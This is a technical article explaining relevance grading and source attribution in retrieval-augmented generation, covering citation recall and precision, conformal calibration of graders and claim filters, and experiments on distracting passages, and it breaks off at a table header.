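# Relevance Grading and Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

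## How a retrieval pipeline answers a question, and where the two checks sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Before the model writes, the system searches a document collection or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input, next to the question. A trained model has no information newer than its training data, and usually none that is private, such as a company's internal rules. Retrieval supplies this missing information and gives the reader documents to check the answer against.

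The search can return unhelpful text, though, and the model can write sentences that the text does not support. Many systems therefore add two checks. A relevance grader is a model or rule that judges, before the answer is written, whether to keep a retrieved passage. Backtracking, also called source attribution, links each statement in the answer to the passage that supports it.

### From documents to an answer

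Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages, often called chunks, because a whole handbook is too long and varied to compare with a single question. In *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Irany and Akwafuo (2026) cut five documents on medical language processing into chunks of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks overlapped by 20%, so that text near a boundary kept some of its context. Well-designed systems also store each passage's heading, date and origin.

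An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings near each other. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the system compares q with each passage vector d, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between the vectors and reaches 1 when they point the same way. The system fetches the k passages with the highest scores. In a collection of millions, it uses an index that skips most of the comparisons but misses a few of the top passages.

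van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, advise adding keyword search, which catches exact names and numbers, and then running a reranker over the top hundred hits. A reranker is a slower model that reads question and passage together and puts the passages in a better order. Six to twelve of them go into the prompt, and the language model writes from there. Even with the right passage in front of it, as *RAG-TESTER* (2026) points out, the model may ignore the evidence, misread it, leave out a detail or add something that no passage contains.

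### Five passages about parental leave

An employee at a fictional company with offices in Ireland and Spain asks the company's internal assistant, "How many weeks of paid parental leave do employees in Ireland get?" The search returns five passages.

| Origin | Text | Similarity | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish handbook, 2023 | Employees in Ireland get 14 weeks of paid parental leave. | 0.89 | Outdated |
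| Irish handbook, 2026 | From 1 January 2026, anyone employed in Ireland may take 20 weeks of parental leave at full pay. | 0.86 | Right |
| Spanish handbook, 2026 | Employees in Spain get 24 weeks of paid parental leave. | 0.85 | Another country |
| Return-to-work page | Parents coming back from leave may ask for shorter hours. | 0.78 | Tangential |
| Managers' guide | Managers record parental leave in the staff portal. | 0.75 | Tangential |

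The assistant answers: "Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks of paid parental leave. They must apply at least six weeks before the leave starts." The 2026 handbook supports the first sentence, but no passage mentions a notice period.

The company and the scores are invented, but the order is realistic. The 2023 rule repeats the question almost word for word, and comparing vectors does not penalize a passage for being out of date. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with supplier tables. The question was which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table for that quarter scored 0.88, but a table covering other periods scored 0.89 because it contained a delay of 14 days, which is close in meaning to "two weeks".

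To measure how common this is, Tian and colleagues took 209 questions, each answered by a single table, and made near-copies of that table that did not contain the answer. The best retriever ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. When it found the right family, it therefore picked the right table about 27% of the time, roughly what random choice would achieve. Near-copies made for the purpose are a harsh test, but the gap was also large on tables that occur naturally in several versions, where one retriever reached the right family 94.8% of the time and the right table 14.3%.

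Ordinary questions show a milder form of the problem. Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, ran 250 general-knowledge questions against 8.83 million documents and had a language model label the hundred nearest documents for each. For 40% of the questions, at most 15 of the hundred were relevant. Relevant documents had an average similarity of 0.77 and irrelevant ones 0.73, too close for a fixed cut-off to separate them well. Retriever bias adds to the problem. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that retrievers prefer short documents and literal matches, whether or not they contain the answer. That bias would favor the 2023 leave rule, which is short and matches the question literally.

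Some of these near-misses are distracting passages, which are close to the topic and don't contain the answer, but make a wrong answer more likely. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence with the birth date of his son Robert. The Spanish leave rule is distracting in the same way because it gives a number of weeks, which is the kind of answer the question calls for.

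### The grader, between retrieval and writing

The grader checks the passages that the search and the reranker deliver, and it can reject all of them. A reranker only changes their order, so if all five passages are useless, it still passes on useless passages. A grader can have a lot to reject. In *Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG*, Jeong (2025) ran 160 business questions against a database of news articles every day for 90 days, kept the top five results, and had a large language model judge whether each article helped to answer its question. The model approved 12.3% of about 45,000 question-article pairs. The questions were broad and the day's news often didn't answer them, so the share would be higher for a well-organized company handbook.

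In the leave example, a good grader discards the Spanish rule, the return-to-work page and the managers' guide. The 2023 rule is harder to filter out because its text answers the question completely, and a grader that doesn't receive the date has no basis for discarding it.

"Relevant" is a loose standard because it can mean anything from sharing a topic with the question to containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter one, under which a context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. The definition needs no answer key, so a system can apply it to a live question. However, the plausible answer may be wrong. For example, the 2023 rule alone would be sufficient context for "14 weeks". Joren and colleagues would class both Irish rules together, without any dates, as insufficient because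 they contradict each other.

At a minimum, the system removes a passage that the grader rejects. If too little remains, it can reword the question and search again, or refuse and tell the employee that it could not find the current policy. Keeping a tangential passage may do no harm, but dropping the 2026 rule removes the answer. The threshold for rejecting a passage determines how strict the grader is. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, uses labelled examples to set that threshold so as to cap a chosen error rate on new cases drawn in the same way.

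### Backtracking, during or after writing

A plain RAG system does not record which passage each sentence is based on. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, stresses that attribution needs its own mechanism. Some systems have the model put a citation after each sentence as it writes. Others attribute the text after it is written.

In that case the system first splits the answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. It pairs each claim with candidate passages. A verifier, an automatic judge, then decides whether a passage supports the claim, meaning that the passage, read as written, is enough to establish it. Researchers often test support as textual entailment, where a passage entails a claim if a person who accepts the passage would have to accept the claim.

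The verifier finds support for "20 weeks" in the 2026 handbook, and the system attaches a citation. The verifier finds none for the six weeks' notice, so the system can flag the sentence, delete it, or search again for a rule on notice periods. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that start a new search when they detect an unsupported claim. The answer's citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, is one of two. Its citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support, is one of one. Precision would fall to one of two if the first sentence also cited the managers' guide.

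Irany and Akwafuo ran a check of this kind on the answers to 25 questions. A separate judge model examined 200 claims and found support for every one. The test used five documents and no expert reviewed the judge's verdicts, so it shows that the procedure can run but shows little about how reliable it is. Irany and Akwafuo also point out that finding support somewhere in the retrieved text is a weaker result than finding a correct citation on each sentence.

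From here on, "backtracking" always means tracing a statement to its source. In computer science it more often means returning from a dead end to an earlier state of a search and trying another branch, and van Duijn and colleagues use it that way in a chapter on agent architectures.

### Relevance, support, truth and reliance

Relevance relates a passage to a question, and support relates a passage to a claim. The managers' guide is somewhat relevant to the employee's question because it is about parental leave, but it doesn't support any claim in the answer.

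An answer is faithful, or grounded, when the retrieved text supports all its claims, whether or not that text is true. An answer of "14 weeks" with a link to the 2023 handbook would be faithful and correctly cited, even though the claim is false. A claim can also be true when the retrieved text doesn't support it. For example, the six weeks' notice may be a real company rule, set out in a document that the search missed.

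Reliance concerns whether the model drew the claim from the passage it cites. Suppose that the company once announced the 20 weeks in a press release, and that the model's training data included it. The model could write "20 weeks" from memory and then cite the 2026 handbook. The employee could still confirm the answer there, but the passage played no part in producing it. Some papers call this property citation faithfulness, which is easily confused with the faithfulness of an answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient, so a right answer is weak evidence that the model took it from the passages. Testing for reliance therefore requires an intervention, such as removing the passage and asking again.

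### Two senses of "hallucination"

Researchers usually present both checks as remedies for hallucination, a word they use in two senses. In the older sense, a hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this sense to machine translation, where the word meant output unrelated to the input sentence, and to summarisation, where it meant any unsupported phrase, even a correct one. Later authors extended the word to fluent statements that are false about the world.

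The senses can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, what counts as true, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence in a conflict.

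In the leave example, the sentence about notice is a hallucination against the source because the retrieved text doesn't support it, whatever the company's rules are. The "14 weeks" figure is a hallucination only against the world, because it is wrong but was copied from the old handbook. Backtracking to that handbook would therefore confirm it.

The phrases "against the source" and "against the world" are clumsier than the technical labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they are more useful here because the labels change meaning from paper to paper. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The sentence about notice is then extrinsic. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo,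 Korba and colleagues call anything the supplied text does not support intrinsic, and use "extrinsic" for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. By their definition, the same sentence is intrinsic. *HalluLens* (2025), the benchmark whose categories they adapt, does not count an answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data and is wrong only because the world has changed.

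### Where the two checks came from

Ranking documents by likely relevance is much older than language models. Van Duijn and colleagues trace it to Karen Spärck Jones's work on weighting search terms in 1972 and the vector comparisons of Gerard Salton's group in 1975. They credit 2020 systems, including REALM and the original RAG, with popularising the use of retrieved text by language models.

Checks on the answer followed quickly. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early ones. GopherCite (2022) used human feedback to score answers for verifiability. RARR (2022) generated sub-questions about a finished response to find further evidence for it. Self-RAG (2023) combined the two checks in one model, which learned to emit special markers that request a search and assess its own output. Schreieder and colleagues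 counted 28 papers on evidence-based text generation from 2023 and 96 from 2024. Zhao and colleagues draw a four-module pipeline from this research, in which one module selects passages after retrieval and another corrects the response after it is written.

Both steps were routine by 2026. The textbook pipeline of van Duijn and colleagues ends with a stage that shows the sources beside the answer and logs the whole process. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes a system that fetches 100 candidate papers for a query. A small open model from Google picks out the relevant ones, then writes a short review with references.

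Pipelines have also grown longer. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a shift from a single search to agents that work through several stages, each using the previous stage's output. Deep research agents take this furthest, searching many times on their own and writing a long report with citations. If an outdated leave rule gets past the grader once, every later stage can end up relying on it.

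## Theory: what each check can guarantee

Whether a verifier is right depends on how support is defined, so the theory of backtracking starts with that definition. For the grader, the main questions are how many useful passages it discards and whether a well-chosen cut-off can cap that number.

### When a passage supports a statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) formally defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". A system produces a statement s at time t and cites parts P of a document collection. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

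Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) is enough to support it, although the reader has to work out the age. How much background knowledge a reader may add is harder to settle. If a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a system might write that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but only a reader who knows that these films make up the trilogy will agree that the passage supports the statement.

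The statement also has to make sense by itself. A tester can't test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to, so the tester first writes out the statement's full meaning in context. In the leave example, "They must apply at least six weeks before the leave starts" becomes "Employees in Ireland must apply at least six weeks before their parental leave starts".

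Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out. They take the source as given and suggest rating its quality separately.

Automatic verifiers replace the reader with an entailment model, φ, which takes a passage and a statement and returns 1 if the passage entails the statement and 0 otherwise.

### Citation recall and precision, worked through

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) use φ to define two scores in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They treat each sentence of an answer as a statement s with a set of citations C. The recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and the cited passages, joined together, entail s, and 0 otherwise. The recall of the answer is the average over its statements.

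Precision belongs to each citation c. A citation is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone.
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other citations support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The precision of the answer is the average over all citations. Here is a longer answer to the question about leave in Ireland:

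| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks of paid parental leave. | Irish handbook, 2026; managers' guide | 1 | 1; 0 |
| That is four weeks less than in Spain. | Irish handbook, 2026; Spanish handbook, 2026 | 1 | 1; 1 |
| They must apply at least six weeks before the leave starts. | Managers' guide | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The managers' guide adds no support for the sentence about 20 weeks, so it scores 0 there. The two handbooks support the comparison with Spain only together, so each scores 1.

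The definition handles some cases badly. If one passage supports all of a sentence and another supports only half, the second counts as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the rule can penalize an answer for citing generously. It also notes that some statements need no citation, whereas under the original rule even a polite closing sentence lowers recall.

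Neither score measures what an answer leaves out. Gao and colleagues tried using the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer and citing that passage. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers covered few of the facts the questions required. The team therefore scores correctness separately.

### Why no property stands in for another

Each case below breaks exactly one of the four properties (relevance, support, truth and reliance) while the other three hold.

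| Claim in the answer | Cited passage | What fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents coming back from leave may ask for shorter hours. | Return-to-work page | Relevance | The employee asked for a number of weeks. |
| Leave in Ireland went up in January 2026. | Irish handbook, 2026 | Support | The model guessed correctly from the words "From 1 January 2026", but the passage would read the same after a cut. |
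| Employees in Ireland get 14 weeks. | Irish handbook, 2023 | Truth | The rule is out of date. |
| Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks. | Irish handbook, 2026 | Reliance | The model wrote the figure from memory. |

Even three of the properties together therefore do not imply the fourth.

A real case comes from VitaminC, a benchmark that pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which refutes it. Both revisions are equally relevant. At most one of the figures can be right, and a verifier cannot determine which from the wording of either revision.

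### What a grader leaves behind

Suppose a search returns 20 passages, 4 of them relevant, and a grader keeps 90% of relevant passages and drops 80% of irrelevant ones. On average, 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 relevant passages and 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 irrelevant ones remain, so the relevant share of the context rises from 20% to 53%. But if the grader's errors are independent, at least one irrelevant passage still gets through about 97% of the time.

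The outcome depends heavily on the share of results that are relevant before grading. In Jeong's test on daily news, that share was 12.3%. With that starting share, the same grader would produce a context that is 39% relevant.

The more passages an answer needs, the more likely the grader is to discard at least one of them. If the grader keeps 90% of relevant passages and its errors are independent, it keeps all three passages needed for an answer with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. With five passages, the probability falls to 59%. To keep all three 95% of the time, the grader would have to keep 98.3% of relevant passages.

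Independence is close to the worst case here. All three passages would survive 70% of the time if the grader never lost two of them on the same question, and 90% of the time if it always lost them together. When any one of the four relevant passages is enough, errors that coincide do more harm than independent ones. The grader loses all four on one question in 10,000 if its errors are independent, and on one in ten if they always coincide. The keep rate per passage is therefore a poor predictor of how often the system can still answer.

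### From a score to a guarantee

The 90% keep rate was an assumption. Split conformal calibration finds a cut-off that secures such a rate, whatever the quality of the grader. With 99 relevant calibration examples and a tolerance of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 relevant passages with their questions, drawn in the same way as the cases the system will meet.
2. Let the grader score each one so that a low score means "relevant". One minus the cosine similarity would do.
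3. Sort the scores. For n examples and a tolerance α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90.
4. Keep a new passage if its score is no higher than the 90th smallest.

To see why this works, add the score of a new relevant passage to the 99 old ones. If nothing sets the new passage apart from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It passes the cut-off exactly when it falls in one of the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of 90/100. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general result, here written for a grader:

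1 − α ≤ P(the grader keeps a new relevant passage) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper bound assumes that no two scores tie. With 99 examples, the keep rate is between 90% and 91%. With fewer than nine examples, k exceeds n, so meeting the target requires keeping everything.

The condition that nothing sets the new passage apart is called exchangeability. Formally, every ordering of the 100 examples must be equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. A redesigned handbook, a different retriever or a change in what employees ask can violate it.

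Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds whatever scores the grader gives, but that bad scores make it useless. If the scores are random noise, for example, the cut-off keeps about 90% of the relevant passages by keeping about 90% of all passages.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A designer has only one set, and the long-run keep rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 examples. With 1,000 examples, the rate typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that size sufficient for most purposes.

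Because the target is an average over questions, a grader could meet it while losing every relevant passage about one country. This could happen if, say, a tenth of the relevant passages concern Ireland and the grader keeps all the others. Calibrating separately for each country prevents this, but requires labelled examples for each one.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, contrasts conformal guarantees with formal verification, which proves a property for every case within an explicit specification. Nobody has an explicit specification of "relevant to an employee's question", so a statistical guarantee is more realistic for the two checks.

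### Early guarantees for the whole pipeline

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first to give a RAG system an end-to-end conformal guarantee. It calibrates one cut-off so that the retrieved set misses the right passage with probability at most α₁. It uses a second cut-off to produce a set of candidate answers, which misses the correct answer with probability at most α₂ when the model is given the right passage. The chance that either step fails is at most α₁ + α₂, so if both are set to 5%, the final set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%.

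The user receives a set of answers and still has to choose among them. The proof also assumes that the right passage is among the top results (20 in the experiments) and that the model writes a correct answer at least once in 30 attempts. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions, so their results don't show how often real questions meet them.

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses a calibration sample to calculate an upper bound on the output's average error, for any error measure between 0 and 1. The true average lies below this bound with a chosen confidence. For example, an observed error of 10% on 1,000 examples gives a bound of about 12% at 95% confidence. *C-RAG* extends the bound to new questions that differ from the calibration questions by a limited amount. It also proves that good retrieval lowers the bound, though only for a simplified single-layer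 model.

Both results concern finished answers. They give no indication of which passage the grader should have dropped or which sentence lacks support.

### Calibrating the grader

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the calibration directly to the grading step. They cut retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and tested two graders, one based on the distance between embeddings and the other on relevance ratings from GPT-4o. On two test collections, both graders kept at least the target share of relevant snippets for every target from 60% to 95%.

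Simple rules did not provide this control. On NeuCLIR, one of the collections, keeping the top 30 snippets for each question retained 76% of the relevant ones. A fixed similarity cut-off of 0.5 also retained 76% on average, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions.

Chakraborty and colleagues put the reduction in context at two- to threefold. The NeuCLIR results that they report next to answer quality are more modest:

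| Target keep rate | Embedding grader: context removed | F1 | GPT-4o grader: context removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 22% | 0.72 | 47% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.70 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 53% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.68 |

F1 here measures how well the answers match facts chosen by human assessors. The filter removes 22–58% of the context, shortening it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The quality gains at the 95% and 90% targets are statistically significant but small, and at 80% the answers are about as good as without a filter, so the main benefit is a shorter prompt.

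Llama 3.3-70B wrote the answers and also produced the relevance labels, and people reviewed a tenth of the labels. The guarantee therefore covers the snippets that Llama labelled relevant. If a labelling model identifies 80% of the truly relevant snippets and makes no other mistakes, a 90% guarantee covers only 72% of them.

A cut-off cannot restore a passage that the search missed. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on the top ten results at a 90% target. On two sets of financial questions, the retriever often failed to find the right passage, and the filter left at least one passage for only 61% and 76% of the questions. Filtering lowered the share of consistent answers, as judged by another model, from 65% to 50% on one set and from 60% to 50% on the other. Where retrieval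 worked, filtering usually helped, with a gain from 53% to 60% in the best case. The researchers suggest measuring how often any passage clears the cut-off before relying on the guarantee.

They state the guarantee as the probability that a passage above the trust threshold is correct. The calibration instead bounds the probability that a correct passage passes the threshold. These two probabilities can differ widely. In the example with 20 passages, the grader keeps 90% of the relevant passages, but only 53% of the passages it keeps are relevant.

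### Evidence for and against a claim

Calibration can also help with backtracking. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that returns two sets of passages for each claim, one that should support it and one that should refute it. An entailment model estimates how likely each passage is to support the claim and how likely it is to contradict it, and each set has its own probability cut-off.

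For the support side, the method records the score of each calibration claim's best-scoring supporting passage. The cut-off is the usual k-th smallest of these scores. If the search returns any passages that support a new claim, the support set contains at least one of them with probability at least 1 − α, because the best-scoring one passes the cut-off with at least that probability. The refutation side works the same way. When the search returns evidence on both sides, both sets contain at least one correct passage with probability at least 1 − 2α.

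On 2,000 VitaminC claims with a 90% target, the support set succeeded for 92.1% of the claims that had support, and the refutation set for 92.9% of those that had refuting evidence. The coronavirus claim got one revision in each set, a contradiction that a method looking only for support would have missed. The average support set held 3.3 passages, though on average fewer than half of them supported the claim.

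For an audit, one supporting passage may not be enough. Jenkins and Cardei offer a variant that calibrates on the worst-scoring supporting passage of each claim. It raised the share of claims with all their supporting passages in the set from 46% to 92%, but the average set grew to 8.3 passages. The same method would solve the grader's problem with questions that need three passages, because if it is calibrated on the worst-scoring of the three, the guarantee covers all three together.

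Coverage fell below target on FEVER, another fact-checking benchmark. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated on 1,500 of its claims and tested on 1,500 others. At an 80% target, the refutation set succeeded only 67.3% of the time. Support coverage was 3.6 to 6.7 points below its targets. They attribute much of this to differences between Wikipedia pages, which make the calibration claims unlike the test claims. Grouping pages by the first letter of their names and giving each group its own cut-off roughly halved the gap in support at the 90% target. They chose this fix after seeing the problem, so the result helps explain the shortfall more than it tests the fix.

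Moving a cut-off between benchmarks did more damage. A cut-off set on FEVER gave 77.9% support coverage on VitaminC instead of 90%, even though the two benchmarks cover the same kind of task. A company should therefore expect to calibrate on its own questions and documents.

The guarantee does not cover the system's verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "abstain". When both sets contain passages, the verdict goes to the side with the highest-scoring passage. Calibration ensures that genuine evidence usually gets into its set, but an irrelevant passage can still outscore that evidence or be the only member of the opposite set. With a weaker entailment model, support coverage at the 90% target slipped only to 87.7% because the sets grew to an average of 6.7 passages, but verdict accuracy dropped from 90% to 52%. Requiring a larger lead before deciding made the weak model's verdicts worse, since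 its most lopsided scores were often wrong.

A small live test shows the same split. Jenkins and Cardei turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, had a model answer them from retrieved passages, and divided the answers into 194 claims. The search had found support for only 18 of these claims, and the support set included at least some of that support for 17 of them. The system still gave the verdict "supported" to 54.5% of the claims without support. It never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence either way. Many of these were the model's statements that the context lacked information, which made the test unusually hard, but a reader who saw only the verdicts would have been badly misled.

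*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses the same calibration to flag at least a fraction 1 − α of unsupported citations.

### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies calibration to the answer itself. The system scores each claim and deletes those at or below a cut-off.

Suppose the leave assistant makes three claims, which a scorer rates 0.9 (20 weeks, true), 0.7 (six weeks' notice, false) and 0.6 (full pay, true). To remove the error, the system has to delete every claim rated 0.7 or lower, including the true one about pay, so this answer's calibration score is 0.7. With 99 answers scored this way and a tolerance of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest calibration score. The probability that a new answer contains no false claim after filtering is then at least 90%.

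If the filter removes every claim from an answer, no false claims remain, so the answer counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested how much this matters by giving models sufficient reference material for each question, so that any failure would come from the answer or the filter. At strict levels, the filter deleted most of the true claims and often returned nothing.

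The guarantee also failed when the calibration data differed from the answers being filtered. Chen and colleagues calibrated with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered the answers of smaller open models. Reliability fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible falsehoods, which they call "distractors". Reliability dropped sharply as the share of falsehoods rose. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration data restored reliability to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A designer would also have to know the share in advance, because calibrating with 10% when the real share was 25% left reliability far below the target.

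In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the filter on systems that search up to three times, using the results of each search to phrase the next. They ran two models on 60 questions from each of three benchmarks. Without a filter, 56–76% of the answers were fully supported. With the filter set to a 95% target, 95.8–97.2% were fully supported, but the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims, and only 10–51% of the answers had any content left.

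Two of the six combinations show how differently the same target can work out:

| Target | GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions: answers with content | Of these, fully supported | Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA: answers with content | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 81% | 78% |
| 90% | 32% | 74% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% | 51% | 94% |

A stricter target improved Llama's answers on TriviaQA, but it made GPT-4o-mini's answers on Natural Questions mostly blank. The non-blank answers were hardly more reliable than at the 80% target, and more than a quarter of them contained an unsupported claim, despite a nominal guarantee of 95%.

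Small samples explain part of this severity. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, so k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, and the answer that was hardest to clean up set the cut-off. The theory predicts a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, which is in line with their results. They split the same 60 questions at random 100 times, which makes the two halves exchangeable by design. The agreement therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how the method would perform in a deployed system whose questions change.

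Deleting claims from an answer can mislead readers even when every remaining claim is true. If an answer reads "Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks. Only those with a year's service qualify", a filter that removes the second sentence leaves a true, well-supported statement that wrongly suggests every employee qualifies. Chen and colleagues propose measuring part of this loss by counting how many of the answers that contained enough correct information before filtering still do afterwards.

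The guarantee is also only as good as the labels that mark which calibration claims are true. Random labelling mistakes mainly make the filter stricter. In a test in *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims that models make about images, flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random cut the error rate from 5.4% to below 0.1% but raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%. Mistakes in one direction can loosen the filter instead. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote an answer also labelled its claims. If a model tends to accept its own errors, false claims enter the calibration data labelled as true, and the cut-off comes out too low.

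## Experiments with irrelevant and insufficient passages

A relevance grader is useful only if the passages it discards would have made answers worse. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, had Falcon-3, a 10-billion-parameter model, answer questions from three benchmarks with and without Wikipedia passages. The passages improved answers on average on all three benchmarks, but on HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts from several articles, they made more than 30% of the answers worse. Many of these losses were probably small, since the measure counts any drop in similarity to the reference answer.

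To find out what causes such losses, researchers add, swap or remove passages while keeping the question and the model fixed.

### Measuring how much a passage distracts

Amiraz and colleagues start from a model's failure to abstain. They give it a question q and one passage p that does not contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect is the probability that it does anything else:

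DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The score takes little compute because the model reads the prompt without generating an answer. A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also gets a high score, so Amiraz and colleagues use the scores mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They retrieved some of their passages and had a model write the others. An ordinary vector search over Wikipedia, with or without a reranker, supplied high-ranking passages that lacked the answer. A modified search subtracted the answer's vector from the question's vector to find text close to the question but far from its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four other kinds of passage, which covered a related topic, described a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer, or gave a wrong answer while calling it uncertain. A filter removed any passage that contained or implied the right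 answer.

Of the written passages, the uncertain statements distracted most and the related-topic ones least. For a question about which film has the song "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B received a passage with the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, followed by one that described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for this model and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Despite such differences, largely the same passages were more distracting across the seven models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

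The main test put one distracting passage next to the right one, in both orders. With only the right passage, the models correctly answered 78.5–84.1% of the questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, while adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Larger size helped only to a limited extent, as Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

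### Why better retrievers make more distracting mistakes

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking are more distracting than those further down, and that a reranker makes the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. This is a selection effect, because a passage without the answer reaches the top only if it looks as if it has one, and a stronger ranker removes the least convincing passages first. In the leave example, a crude search might return the managers' guide by mistake, while a good one returns the Spanish rule, which looks like an answer because it contains a number of weeks.

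The comparison covers only passages that lack the answer. The finding is no reason to prefer a weak retriever, because a better one also returns fewer of these passages. It suggests that a reranker's score is a poor way to grade passages, because the reranker has already given high scores to the ones it misjudged as useful.

### Training on distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two small Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In the "hard" training set, half the questions came with one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half with five distracting ones. Two comparison sets used ordinary search results. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on other questions from Natural Questions:

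| Training passages | Correct when a passage has the answer | Correct when none does | Overall |
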